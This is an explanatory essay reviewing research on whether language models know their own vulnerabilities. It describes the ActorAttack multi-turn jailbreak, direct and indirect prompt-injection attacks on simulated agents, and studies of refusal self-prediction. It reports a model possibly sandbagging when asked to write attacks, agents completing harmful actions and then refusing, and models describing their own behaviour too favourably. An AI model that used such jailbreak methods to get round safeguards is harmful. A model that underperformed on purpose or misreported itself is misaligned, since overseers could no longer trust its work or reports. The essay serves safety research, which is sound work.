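# Do language models know their own vulnerabilities? Self-knowledge and the ActorAttack method

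## Jailbreaks, and what it could mean for a model to know its weaknesses

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content this training should make it refuse. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a jailbreak called ActorBreaker, originally named ActorAttack. It uses harmless-looking questions about people and things that a language model has linked to a forbidden subject. The method requires less self-knowledge than the title claims. Better evidence on whether models know their vulnerabilities comes from other experiments, in which researchers ask models to predict their own refusals or explain why an attack on them failed.

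### Pre-training and safety training

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, when the developer trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This procedure doesn't separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. A model has to learn chemistry to predict a chemistry textbook well, and it learns about poisons and fraud from text about them in the same way. Developers can filter out some of the worst documents, but a good deal of harmful knowledge follows from ordinary subjects, and no filter removes that. The model also learns which people, books, companies, laws and events are associated with which subject, and ActorAttack depends on these associations.

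Safety training comes afterwards. In one common form, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the preferred ones. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Developers also add successful attacks to the training data, with a refusal as the correct reply. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that run over several messages, lists both methods, along with defences that operate while the model is in use.

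Safety training mostly leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. Jailbreaks are evidence of this, because a successful one draws out the same content that the model refuses to give when asked directly. The model has learned to refuse certain kinds of request, and a question that looks unlike the harmful requests in its training data may not trigger a refusal. Ren and colleagues call the gap between those requests and ordinary questions on related topics a natural distribution shift, and they give it as the reason their attack works.

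### Attacks and how researchers score them

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. People do it by hand, but slowly, and researchers increasingly give the job to language models. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the automatic methods as repeating two steps: working out why the last attempt failed, then writing a better one.

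A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads the aim over several, so that no single message states it in full and a filter that checks messages one at a time may not detect it. Li and colleagues describe a multi-turn attack with three roles. The attacker, which may be a person, a fixed template or another language model, writes the questions. The victim is the model under test, which answers each question using the earlier conversation as context. The judge, usually a language model too, scores the result against the original harmful request. If $s_t$ is the judge's score after turn $t$, the attack succeeds when $s_t \geq \tau$ for some turn $t \leq N$, where $\tau$ is a threshold and $N$ is the maximum number of turns allowed.

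The threshold matters a lot. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 stands for a full and detailed answer to the harmful request, a researcher who counts only 5s will report fewer successes than one who also counts 4s, on exactly the same transcripts. (The judge is also a different thing from the safety filter in a deployed product. The judge receives the attacker's true aim as an input, while the filter has only the conversation to go on, so a judge that spots every success tells us little about how easily a filter could have stopped one.)

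The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Many researchers take their requests from HarmBench, a public set that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, so different attacks face comparable requests, but the attacks do not always get the same number of attempts. ASR@k is the success rate when the attacker has k separate attempts at each request and needs only one to succeed.

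Suppose each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so ASR@3 is about 66%. With ten attempts it is 97%. (The general formula is $1-(1-p)^k$, for a success chance of $p$ per attempt.) The rate rises only because the attacker has more attempts, not because the attack is better. The effect is weaker in practice because real requests differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, the attack always succeeds on 30% of the requests and never on the other 70%, so ASR@3 is still 30%. A single-attempt rate of 30% is therefore compatible with an ASR@3 anywhere between 30% and 66%, even if repeated attempts at any one request are independent, and a reader cannot convert one figure into the other without the results for each request. Reporting a large k is legitimate, since a real attacker can try again too, but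 it is misleading to compare one attack at k = 3 with another at k = 1.

### The paper and its two titles

Ren and colleagues first released their paper in October 2024 under the title "Derail Yourself". In 2025 they retitled it and renamed the method ActorBreaker, though their public code still uses the name ActorAttack. The paper appeared that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in Vienna and was named an Outstanding Paper.

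ActorAttack requires the attacker to list people and things with a real connection to the forbidden subject, and the victim to recognise them when a question mentions them. Neither needs any view about what the victim will refuse, and they can be different models. The titles alone would lead a reader to expect an experiment on self-knowledge, perhaps one where a model identifies the gaps in its own defences, but the method does not depend on such knowledge.

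### Three senses of "know"

"Know" could mean only that a model holds associations between a forbidden subject and other things. ActorAttack relies on this undemanding sense. A library catalogue that links burglary to locksmiths holds the same sort of association, but we wouldn't say it knows how to get past the library's alarm. To show that a model has such associations, a researcher can ask for them and check that they are real. To show that they are weaknesses, the researcher must also find that questions following the links get forbidden content out of the victim model more often than equally polite questions that don't. To show that they are the victim's own weaknesses, as "their" in the title implies, links from the victim should work better against it than links from another model. Models pre-trained on similar web text probably share most of these associations. If so, they share the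 weakness too, and any capable model could list the links.

A model might also know its weaknesses in the sense that it can predict its own behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested this by asking a model whether it would refuse a request, then making the same request in a fresh conversation and comparing the prediction with the outcome. The fresh conversation is essential because a model that has just predicted a refusal may refuse for the sake of consistency. But a model can also predict correctly from general knowledge about chatbots. Of Gondil's 300 basic requests, 50 were clearly safe and 50 clearly harmful, and anyone familiar with chatbots could guess the outcome for most of those. Gondil reports no comparison with another model's predictions, so the experiment cannot separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI assistants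 in general.

A model could also forecast its reply to every plainly worded request without being able to predict which indirect approaches would get past its refusals. Its forecasts are evidence about whether it knows its vulnerabilities only if they cover the attacks themselves, including the ones that succeed.

In the most demanding sense, a model knows its weaknesses if it can find or explain its own failures. Because an explanation can be fluent but false, Kang and colleagues judge it by how much it helps an attacker. After an attack on an AI agent fails, they ask the agent, in the same session, what stopped the attack. They then pass the answer to a separate attacker and count how often later attacks succeed. With the attacker held fixed, a better diagnosis should produce more successes. They compare the agent with an outside critic, which is the same underlying model in a new session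 with a record of what happened. This comparison tests whether it helps to see the original session's instructions, tool results and reasoning, but not whether the model diagnoses itself better than a different model would.

### Whether a model does better on itself than another model does

Self-prediction and self-diagnosis therefore need the same control, a comparison with an outsider. Philosophers call the special relation a person has to their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, as other people would have to. The paper also describes a case where a language model seemed to have similar access. After writing a sentence, the model could report its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later work showed that the reports followed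 the style of the sentence, so an outsider who read it could have made the same guess. When the researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this comparison experimentally. The researchers trained a model, M1, to answer questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, such as whether its answer would be an even number. They then trained a second model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. If M1 still predicts itself better than M2 does on new material, it must be using information that the examples don't contain. With Llama 70B as M1 and the generally stronger GPT-4o as M2, M1's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. M1 also kept predicting itself well after further training changed its behaviour.

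That result has limits that matter for jailbreaks. Before the training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, the method failed on tasks with long outputs, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. Predicting a conversation of five or six turns with an attacker is more like predicting the story than predicting the even number.

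A more basic objection, raised in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that differences in training data and design between M1 and M2 could alone produce an advantage for M1. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work which found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model has no extra benefit in predicting itself beyond being most similar to itself. On this account, a close relative of M1, such as another version from the same developer, would do nearly as well as M1. That is good enough for a red team, which can use the relative, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a model knows itself.

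Later attempts to find privileged access have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the swap with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. On claims about either model's behaviour, the other model did as well as the model itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes privileged access as possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable, which I think is a fair summary of the evidence so far.

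Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, add a simpler control by changing the subject of the question. They measured how twelve model configurations from six labs behaved on nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and of giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviours and scored the predictions by correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the models could see the exact test questions, the average correlation was +0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at +0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate, at +0.35. Most of the models' apparent self-knowledge was therefore a fair general understanding of how AI assistants behave.

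A null result of this kind is weak evidence when models all behave alike, because there is almost nothing specific to any one model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on their capability test was specific to the individual model, compared with as much as 97% on tests of whether agents follow policy. The same caution applies to refusals. If every model refuses the same blatant requests and answers the same innocent ones, no model can predict its own responses to them better than other models can, so a fair test has to include requests that some models refuse and others answer.

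## Experiments that ask models to predict their own refusals

Gondil tested whether models can predict their own refusals, the behaviour that a jailbreak has to overcome. The test used 300 requests on ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic has five clearly safe requests, five that are edgy but benign, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. The clearly harmful ones come from AdvBench, an older public set of harmful instructions. Gondil added two paraphrases of every request, for a total of 900 wordings.

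The model predicts whether it will refuse and rates its confidence and the harm of the request, each from 1 to 5. An automated classifier labels the reply from the fresh conversation as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counts partial refusals as refusals. The four models produced 3,754 pairs of prediction and outcome.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Accuracy at top confidence |
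|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 76.3% |

### Sensitivity and bias

A model can have low accuracy because it can't tell the requests it will refuse from the ones it will answer, or because it leans towards predicting one outcome. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Here the "signal" is a coming refusal. The hit rate $H$ is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted one. Sensitivity and bias are then

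$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that $z(50\%) = 0$.

A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have $z$ values of 1.64 and −1.28, giving a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.18. The negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusals. A d′ of zero would mean that the predictions had no relation to the behaviour. A model that predicted a refusal every time would have a d′ of zero, because its false-alarm rate would equal its hit rate.

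Llama was better than GPT-5.2 at separating the requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but its accuracy was much lower because it predicted far too many refusals. It was wrong about 31% of the requests it consistently answered and only 1% of those it consistently refused.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own refusals more accurately than Sonnet 4, but its sensitivity (d′) was slightly lower, so the gain came from a change in bias. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and failed to predict one only 3 times. Because the models answer most of these requests, predicting too many refusals lowers accuracy more than predicting too few. The gain therefore does not support Gondil's interpretation that newer models have better access to their own safety policies.

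All of these scores count partial refusals as refusals. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, which a yes-or-no prediction can't describe.

### Requests that a model refuses only some of the time

Gondil also sorted the requests by how often each model refused them. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, d′ fell by 40 to 75%. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on requests the model consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

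With three wordings per request, a refusal rate can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one (Llama had some extra wordings). A mixed request is therefore one where the model refused one or two of the three, whether because of the phrasing or by chance. Anyone who always guessed the more common outcome for such a request would be right two times in three. Accuracy on the mixed requests was 75 to 79% for the Claude models, 66 to 69% for GPT-5.2 and 56 to 67% for Llama, so only the Claude models clearly beat that guess. (Gondil also remarks that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%, and concludes that true ambiguity is rare. Three wordings can't produce a rate in that range, so the conclusion doesn't follow.)

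Gondil argues that the drop is not a failure of self-knowledge, because variable behaviour is harder for anyone to predict. That is right to the extent that the variation is due to chance. But the requests on which a model's behaviour varies matter most for jailbreaks, since an attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase. GPT-5.2 had 75 such requests out of 300, and the Claude models had 32 to 38.

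Errors were most common on the "likely harmful" requests. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of these, compared with 9.0% of the "borderline" requests. The labels are a little misleading, because models refused just 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the likely harmful ones, so the real uncertainty was at the "likely harmful" level, one above "borderline".

Gondil names weapons as the hardest topic for every model, with accuracy between 85.6% and 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech. Gondil suggests that weapons are hard because legitimate questions about history or chemistry overlap with dangerous ones. Each topic had only 30 requests, so a few errors can change which topics rank as hardest.

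Some models' confidence ratings help identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 gave top confidence to 85% of its predictions and got 98.3% of those right, compared with about 80% of the rest. A developer could send the less confident cases to a human reviewer. This would achieve little with GPT-5.2, which gave top confidence to 87% of all its predictions and 80% of its wrong ones, so its rating is almost no guide to whether a prediction is right. Llama was less accurate at top confidence than overall.

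### How much a harm label predicts

Gondil concludes that safety training gives models representations of harm that they can partly access. But an outsider who judged only how harmful each request looks might predict the refusals equally well.

Gondil's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurately an outsider could predict refusals. Suppose the outsider predicts a refusal for every request labelled likely or clearly harmful and an answer for all the others, and the model refuses every clearly harmful request and none of the mild ones. The outsider is then wrong about 43% of the 150 likely harmful wordings and about one borderline wording, or roughly 65 of 900. That is 93% accuracy, the same as Sonnet 4 achieved when predicting itself. The assumption about refusals fits Sonnet 4 well, because its d′, c and error counts imply about 240 refusals and the assumed rates give 236.

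Sonnet 4 still had some information about individual requests that the five-level harm label lacks. On the likely harmful requests, where the label leaves real uncertainty, its predictions were right 79% of the time, against 57% for the outsider's rule. It lost that advantage by predicting refusals for borderline requests that it went on to answer. The extra information might be a finer reading of the harm, which another capable model could match, or knowledge of its own habits.

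The prediction prompt asks for a harm rating in the same reply, so a model can easily base its prediction on how harmful the request seems. Measuring how well the harm rating alone predicts refusals could help check this.

A simple program with no access to a model can learn a good part of the pattern in its refusals from the text of requests. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) describes a classifier that predicted from a question's text whether ChatGPT would refuse it, and was right on 76% of 985 hand-labelled questions. This figure isn't a baseline for Gondil's, because the questions were different and ChatGPT was an early version.

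Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of privileged access must not be solvable from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words, before the model had processed them, did as well or better, so success did not require introspection even though the labels came from inside the model. Singh and colleagues also tested a variant of the task in which the labels were no longer linked to the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Refusal prediction is at least as exposed to this problem, because the harm in a plain request is evident from its text.

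### What a cross-prediction test would add

Gondil's design lacks the control used by Binder and colleagues, who trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. To apply this control to refusals, researchers would train both models on some examples of which requests the first model refuses, then have both predict the rest.

Llama was 17 points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior on the simple tasks. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, compared with Llama's 48.5% on itself.

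In the experiment closest to refusals, by contrast, Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction. The task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5%. Giving way to a user and refusing a request are both broad habits that models learn in training, whereas the second letter of an answer is a detail of one output. I would guess that predicting refusals is more like predicting when a model gives way, though nobody has shown this.

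A simpler version of the control needs no training. Gondil's four models all predicted their behaviour on the same requests, so a researcher could score each model's predictions against the other three models' refusals. These scores could differ from those against the model's own refusals, because the models did not all refuse the same wordings. The reported scores imply that GPT-5.2 refused about 360 of the 900 wordings and Sonnet 4 about 240, so they must have behaved differently on at least 120.

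Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison for behaviours other than refusal. A model's answers about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. When given a summary of the situation, frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves, although a small advantage can't be ruled out.

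Blandfort and Pawar also found that models describe themselves too favourably. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. A similar bias about refusals would make models predict that they will refuse harmful requests that they then answer. In Gondil's data, Sonnet 4 and Llama lean that way, while GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 lean slightly the other way, so the bias may not apply to every model.

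*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes safety prompts in a broader benchmark of questions to models about their own behaviour. It subtracts from each model's score the score of a dummy predictor based only on the model's overall habits. If edits to a prompt change a model's answer 5% of the time, then always predicting "no change" scores 95% without any knowledge of particular cases. On Gondil's requests, always predicting that Sonnet 4 would answer would be right about 73% of the time, which makes 93% less impressive.

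Current models beat the dummy predictor in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, but not by much, and some of their failures bear directly on jailbreaks. In one case, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on this kind of question and then had them predict each other's behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

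The best evidence on the other side comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models without any special training. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a future answer and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. Naphade and colleagues deliberately picked material on which models differ, such as dilemmas that divided three judge models, which makes an advantage easier to detect. But their tasks don't involve refusals, and the nearest test, on giving way to users, found no such advantage, so it would be a stretch to apply the result to safety behaviour.

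### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that predicts its refusals by judging whether a request is harmful will be right only if it refuses the requests it recognises as harmful. Several experiments show that models often fail to refuse such requests.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, tested whether models could recognise jailbreak prompts as harmful, and separately how they replied when simply given the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B recognised all the harmful requests disguised by one published jailbreak but resisted only 34%. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 84% of 500 prompts from another jailbreak and resisted 8%. *SDGO* (2025), which presents a training method meant to close this gap, reports that the much larger Qwen2.5 72B identified every harmful request but resisted 21%.

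A recognition rate of 100% means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that called every prompt harmful would also score 100%. Tests of SAGE, a defence by Ding and colleagues, provide some reassurance. SAGE tells the model to check a request for harm and then refuse or help accordingly. On three small models, it cut the average success rate of seven jailbreaks from 57–74% to 1–5%. Qwen2.5 7B solved 93% of a set of school maths problems with or without SAGE, and Llama's score rose from 88 to 91% with it, so the models were evidently not flagging everything. Harmless questions about weapons or drugs would be a harder test, because they are more difficult to tell from attacks than maths problems are.

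Asking a model to judge a prompt's safety seems to change how it processes the prompt. Ding and colleagues compared models' internal states at the end of harmless, plainly harmful and jailbreak prompts. The states for jailbreak prompts had shifted towards those for harmless prompts, and adding an instruction to judge safety shifted them back towards those for harmful prompts. This is a correlation on a two-dimensional plot, so it can't show what causes the refusals.

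*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions, or patterns of activity. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the harm.

The gap also appears when harmful requests are not disguised. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of assistant that runs on smart glasses and responds to what the wearer sees and asks. Their benchmark pairs 2,902 harmful requests with first-person video. They scored refusal separately from understanding, and counted a request as understood only if the model identified both the user's intent and the harm that would follow. Across nine models, the assistants refused 50.2% of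 the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not.

Gemini 3 Flash identified the harm in 70.7% of the requests and answered half of those. In response to a request about secretly recording someone, it identified the intent, the victim and the loss of privacy, but helped anyway. VITA-1.5, a small open model, refused 26% of the requests, mostly without identifying the harm. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 refused 88% of the requests in which it identified the harm, so the gap between identifying harm and refusing varies widely between models.

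These findings suggest how Gondil's method could fail on a jailbreak. The prediction prompt asks the model to assess a request before replying, which is close to the judging condition in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B predicted a refusal whenever it recognised harm. It recognised one jailbreak as harmful every time but resisted it only 34% of the time, so 66% of its predictions for that jailbreak would be wrong. Its self-predictions would be least accurate on the prompts that exploit its weaknesses. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured self-prediction on such prompts, but testing it would take few resources.

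### From single requests to conversations

Gondil used single, plainly worded requests. Ding and colleagues used disguised jailbreaks, but each prompt still contains the whole harmful aim, so a model can find it when told to look. Against a multi-turn attack like ActorAttack, a model could correctly predict that it will answer each question, and have good reason to answer each one, without foreseeing what the answers will provide when combined.

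A better test would show a model the start of a conversation and ask whether it will give the forbidden content by the end. Part of Zeng and colleagues' training data comes closest to this. They take a conversation between a model and a simulated user, change something partway through, and replay the rest. The model has to predict how a judge will score its behaviour after the change, without seeing the full conversation. Training on this task alone improved two models' self-prediction on single prompts and made a third model's worse. Zeng and colleagues note that their benchmark does not yet cover multi-turn interaction. Asking a model why an attack on it failed avoids part of the difficulty, because the conversation has already happened.

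## Experiments in which models diagnose or attack themselves

Kang and colleagues asked AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email accounts and databases, why attacks on them had failed. The researchers also had agents write the next attack. For each task, they used either the target, meaning the session that had just resisted the attack, or a separate session.

The tasks come from a benchmark that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, and take place in simulated copies of products such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated system to see whether, for example, an unauthorised payment went through, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the agent only writes something alarming. In a direct attack, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user's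 request is innocent, but the attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

### Explaining a failed attack

When outside sessions served as both critic and attack writer, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of the tasks. The success rate rose to 63.2% when the target was the critic and an outside session wrote the attacks, but fell to 46.2% when the target also had to write the next attack. The table gives the success rates for each agent, meaning a model together with the software framework that runs it.

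| Agent | Attack | Outside critic and writer | Target as critic, outside writer | Target as critic and writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | Direct | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| | Indirect | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| | Indirect | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Direct | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| | Indirect | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |
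| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| | Indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| | Indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

The GPT-5.5 rows come from a separate test on a selected subset of the tasks, and the overall figures leave them out.

Using the target model as the critic helped in all ten rows of the table, by an average of 7.4 percentage points for indirect attacks but only 2.9 for direct ones. Direct attacks are more like jailbreaks, because the agent has to refuse a harmful request rather than ignore a stranger's instructions. The evidence that a model can usefully explain its own refusals therefore comes from the direct attacks, which had the smaller gain and, judging by the overall averages, made up only about a third of the tasks.

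Kang and colleagues don't report the number of tasks, attempts allowed or runs, so readers can't tell whether a gain of 2.9 points is more than chance. Results vary widely by type of harm. With the target as critic on OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks that take over an account rose from 57.1% to 95.2%, but that of indirect attacks on refund rules fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The largest gain in any domain was 22.3 points, for direct attacks on office workflow tasks. Readers can't check this gain against the detailed results, because those printed for workflow tasks are identical to those for telecom tasks.

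### Why the gain isn't evidence of special self-knowledge

The outside critic is the same model as the target, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it would share any special insight the model had into its own weaknesses. The two differ only in their context, which is the text a model processes when it answers. The target's context includes any reasoning it wrote along the way.

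To test how much the reasoning matters, Kang and colleagues removed it from the target's session, left the rest of the history in place, and asked for the diagnosis again. An outside writer still wrote the next attack. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 17% for indirect attacks and from 42% to 25% for direct ones. With GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI SDK, it fell from 82% to 67% for indirect attacks and from 71% to 65% for direct ones.

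These drops of 6 to 17 points are about as large as the gains from using the target as critic. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.1's success rates with full context differ from those in the main experiment, so the tasks were probably different. Still, access to the reasoning could account for most of the target's advantage, and another critic could use that reasoning just as well, since it is text. Kang and colleagues do not specify what the outside critic's record contained, so part of the gain may be due only to that record being poor.

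Two further comparisons would help. The first would give the outside critic the target's complete context, including its reasoning. If the gap closed, the gain would have come from information the critic lacked. The second would give that context to a different model, which is the control that any claim of privileged access needs. Whether the gain comes from extra information or privileged access hardly matters to a red team, since the easiest way to get a diagnosis with full context is to ask the session that already has it.

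Kang and colleagues ask the target model to identify where the attack failed, what stopped it, and what a later attempt would need to change. Suggesting changes is a step towards writing the attack, and the target does this far more readily than it writes the attack itself.

### Understanding an attack without being willing to write one

The attack success rate fell by 17 points when the target wrote the next attack, even though the target had diagnosed the failure in the same way in both conditions. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks and from 10.1% to 33.0% of individual steps.

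Nearly all of this rise came from GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw, which went from refusing almost no tasks to refusing 84.0%. The same model on the OpenAI SDK refused only 3.6% of tasks when it had to write the attack, so its willingness evidently depends heavily on the software around it. Gemini had refusals on 71 to 80% of tasks in all three set-ups, yet attacks on it succeeded on about 43% of tasks when it was the critic and an outside session wrote the attack. Some tasks must therefore have had both a refusal and a success. This can happen when a later attempt works, or within one attempt, since Chen and colleagues found that agents on Google's framework often carry out a harmful action and then refuse.

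Attack success fell by 22 to 25 points for GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI SDK, and refusals don't explain the drop. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was sandbagging, or performing below its ability, by writing attacks that left out what its own diagnosis recommended. They note that they observed only the weaker attacks and no motive. Another possible explanation is that the target had less help than the outside session, which would weaken its attacks even if it made a full effort. The outside session specialises in writing attacks and keeps a history of earlier attempts, and the attacker that Chen and colleagues built for the benchmark can draw on more than 200 attack strategies.

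The "poor proposer" in the paper's title fits GPT-5.1 much better than GPT-5.5. On GPT-5.5, replacing the outside writer with the target lowered the result by between 2.4 and 10.6 points. Kang and colleagues describe the ordering of the three set-ups as unchanged on GPT-5.5, but only the best set-up is the same. In three of the four GPT-5.5 rows, the target working alone did better than the two outside sessions.

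A model's success at attacking itself is therefore a poor measure of what it knows about its weaknesses. It can score low because it doesn't know them, is unwilling to attack, or is poorly equipped to do so. Developers who relied on self-attack alone would also have overestimated the safety of these agents, because self-attack succeeded 46.2% of the time, while dividing the work differently raised the rate to 63.2%.

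### Attackers that refuse to attack

Models also sometimes refuse to write attacks on other sessions of themselves. In *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a benchmark of 466 medical questions, an attacker model tries over three follow-up messages to get unsafe advice from a chatbot. Sheoran and Hao told the attacker that it was an expert testing the safety of medical AI. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked another session of itself, it refused to write 7.9% of the messages at turn two, 32.2% at turn three and 53.9% at turn four. GPT-4o-mini, given the same instructions, never refused in 1,398 messages.

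Sheoran and Hao's software did not detect the attacker's refusals, so it passed each one to the victim as if a patient had written it. The victim then usually had nothing dangerous to answer, which made it look safer than it was. The attacker's prompt also contained the whole conversation so far, including any earlier refusals, and these could well have made further refusals more likely. The rising refusal rate may therefore partly reflect the faulty set-up, as well as the growing amount of harmful content in the conversation.

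In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 also refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and the researchers trained a dedicated attacker instead. OpenAI has a simpler option, an internal "helpful-only" model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used such a model in one of their tests in *GPT-Red*.

An attacking model can also become unwilling partway through a conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, attacked nine target models in ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, sometimes citing ethical limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for detail. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the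 target or lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

The study's 97.14% success rate means that 68 of the 70 harmful requests drew at least one reply with the maximum harm score. Each request had 360 chances to draw one, from ten turns in each of 36 pairings of attacker and victim. Even in cybercrime, the category with the highest rate, only 7.89% of individual replies reached the maximum. As a victim, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the maximum score for only two of the 70 requests across all four attackers, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 63.

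The journal version, by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), adds a test with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker. This model doesn't reason before answering, and the researchers chose it because it rarely refuses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the victims' replies averaged 0.885, compared with 1.845 when DeepSeek-R1 attacked, and only four of 900 reached the maximum. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for this kind of attack. One non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B, which does reason, averaged only 0.55. But the test does show that a model can be willing to attack without being good at it, since DeepSeek-V3 was willing and nearly always failed.

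The attackers did not need to know their own weaknesses to do any of this. Hagendorff and colleagues had listed persuasive strategies in the attackers' instructions, and found that the attackers mostly kept to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a victim, so the experiment included a model attacking itself, but the averages for Gemini as attacker combine those conversations with its attacks on eight other models.

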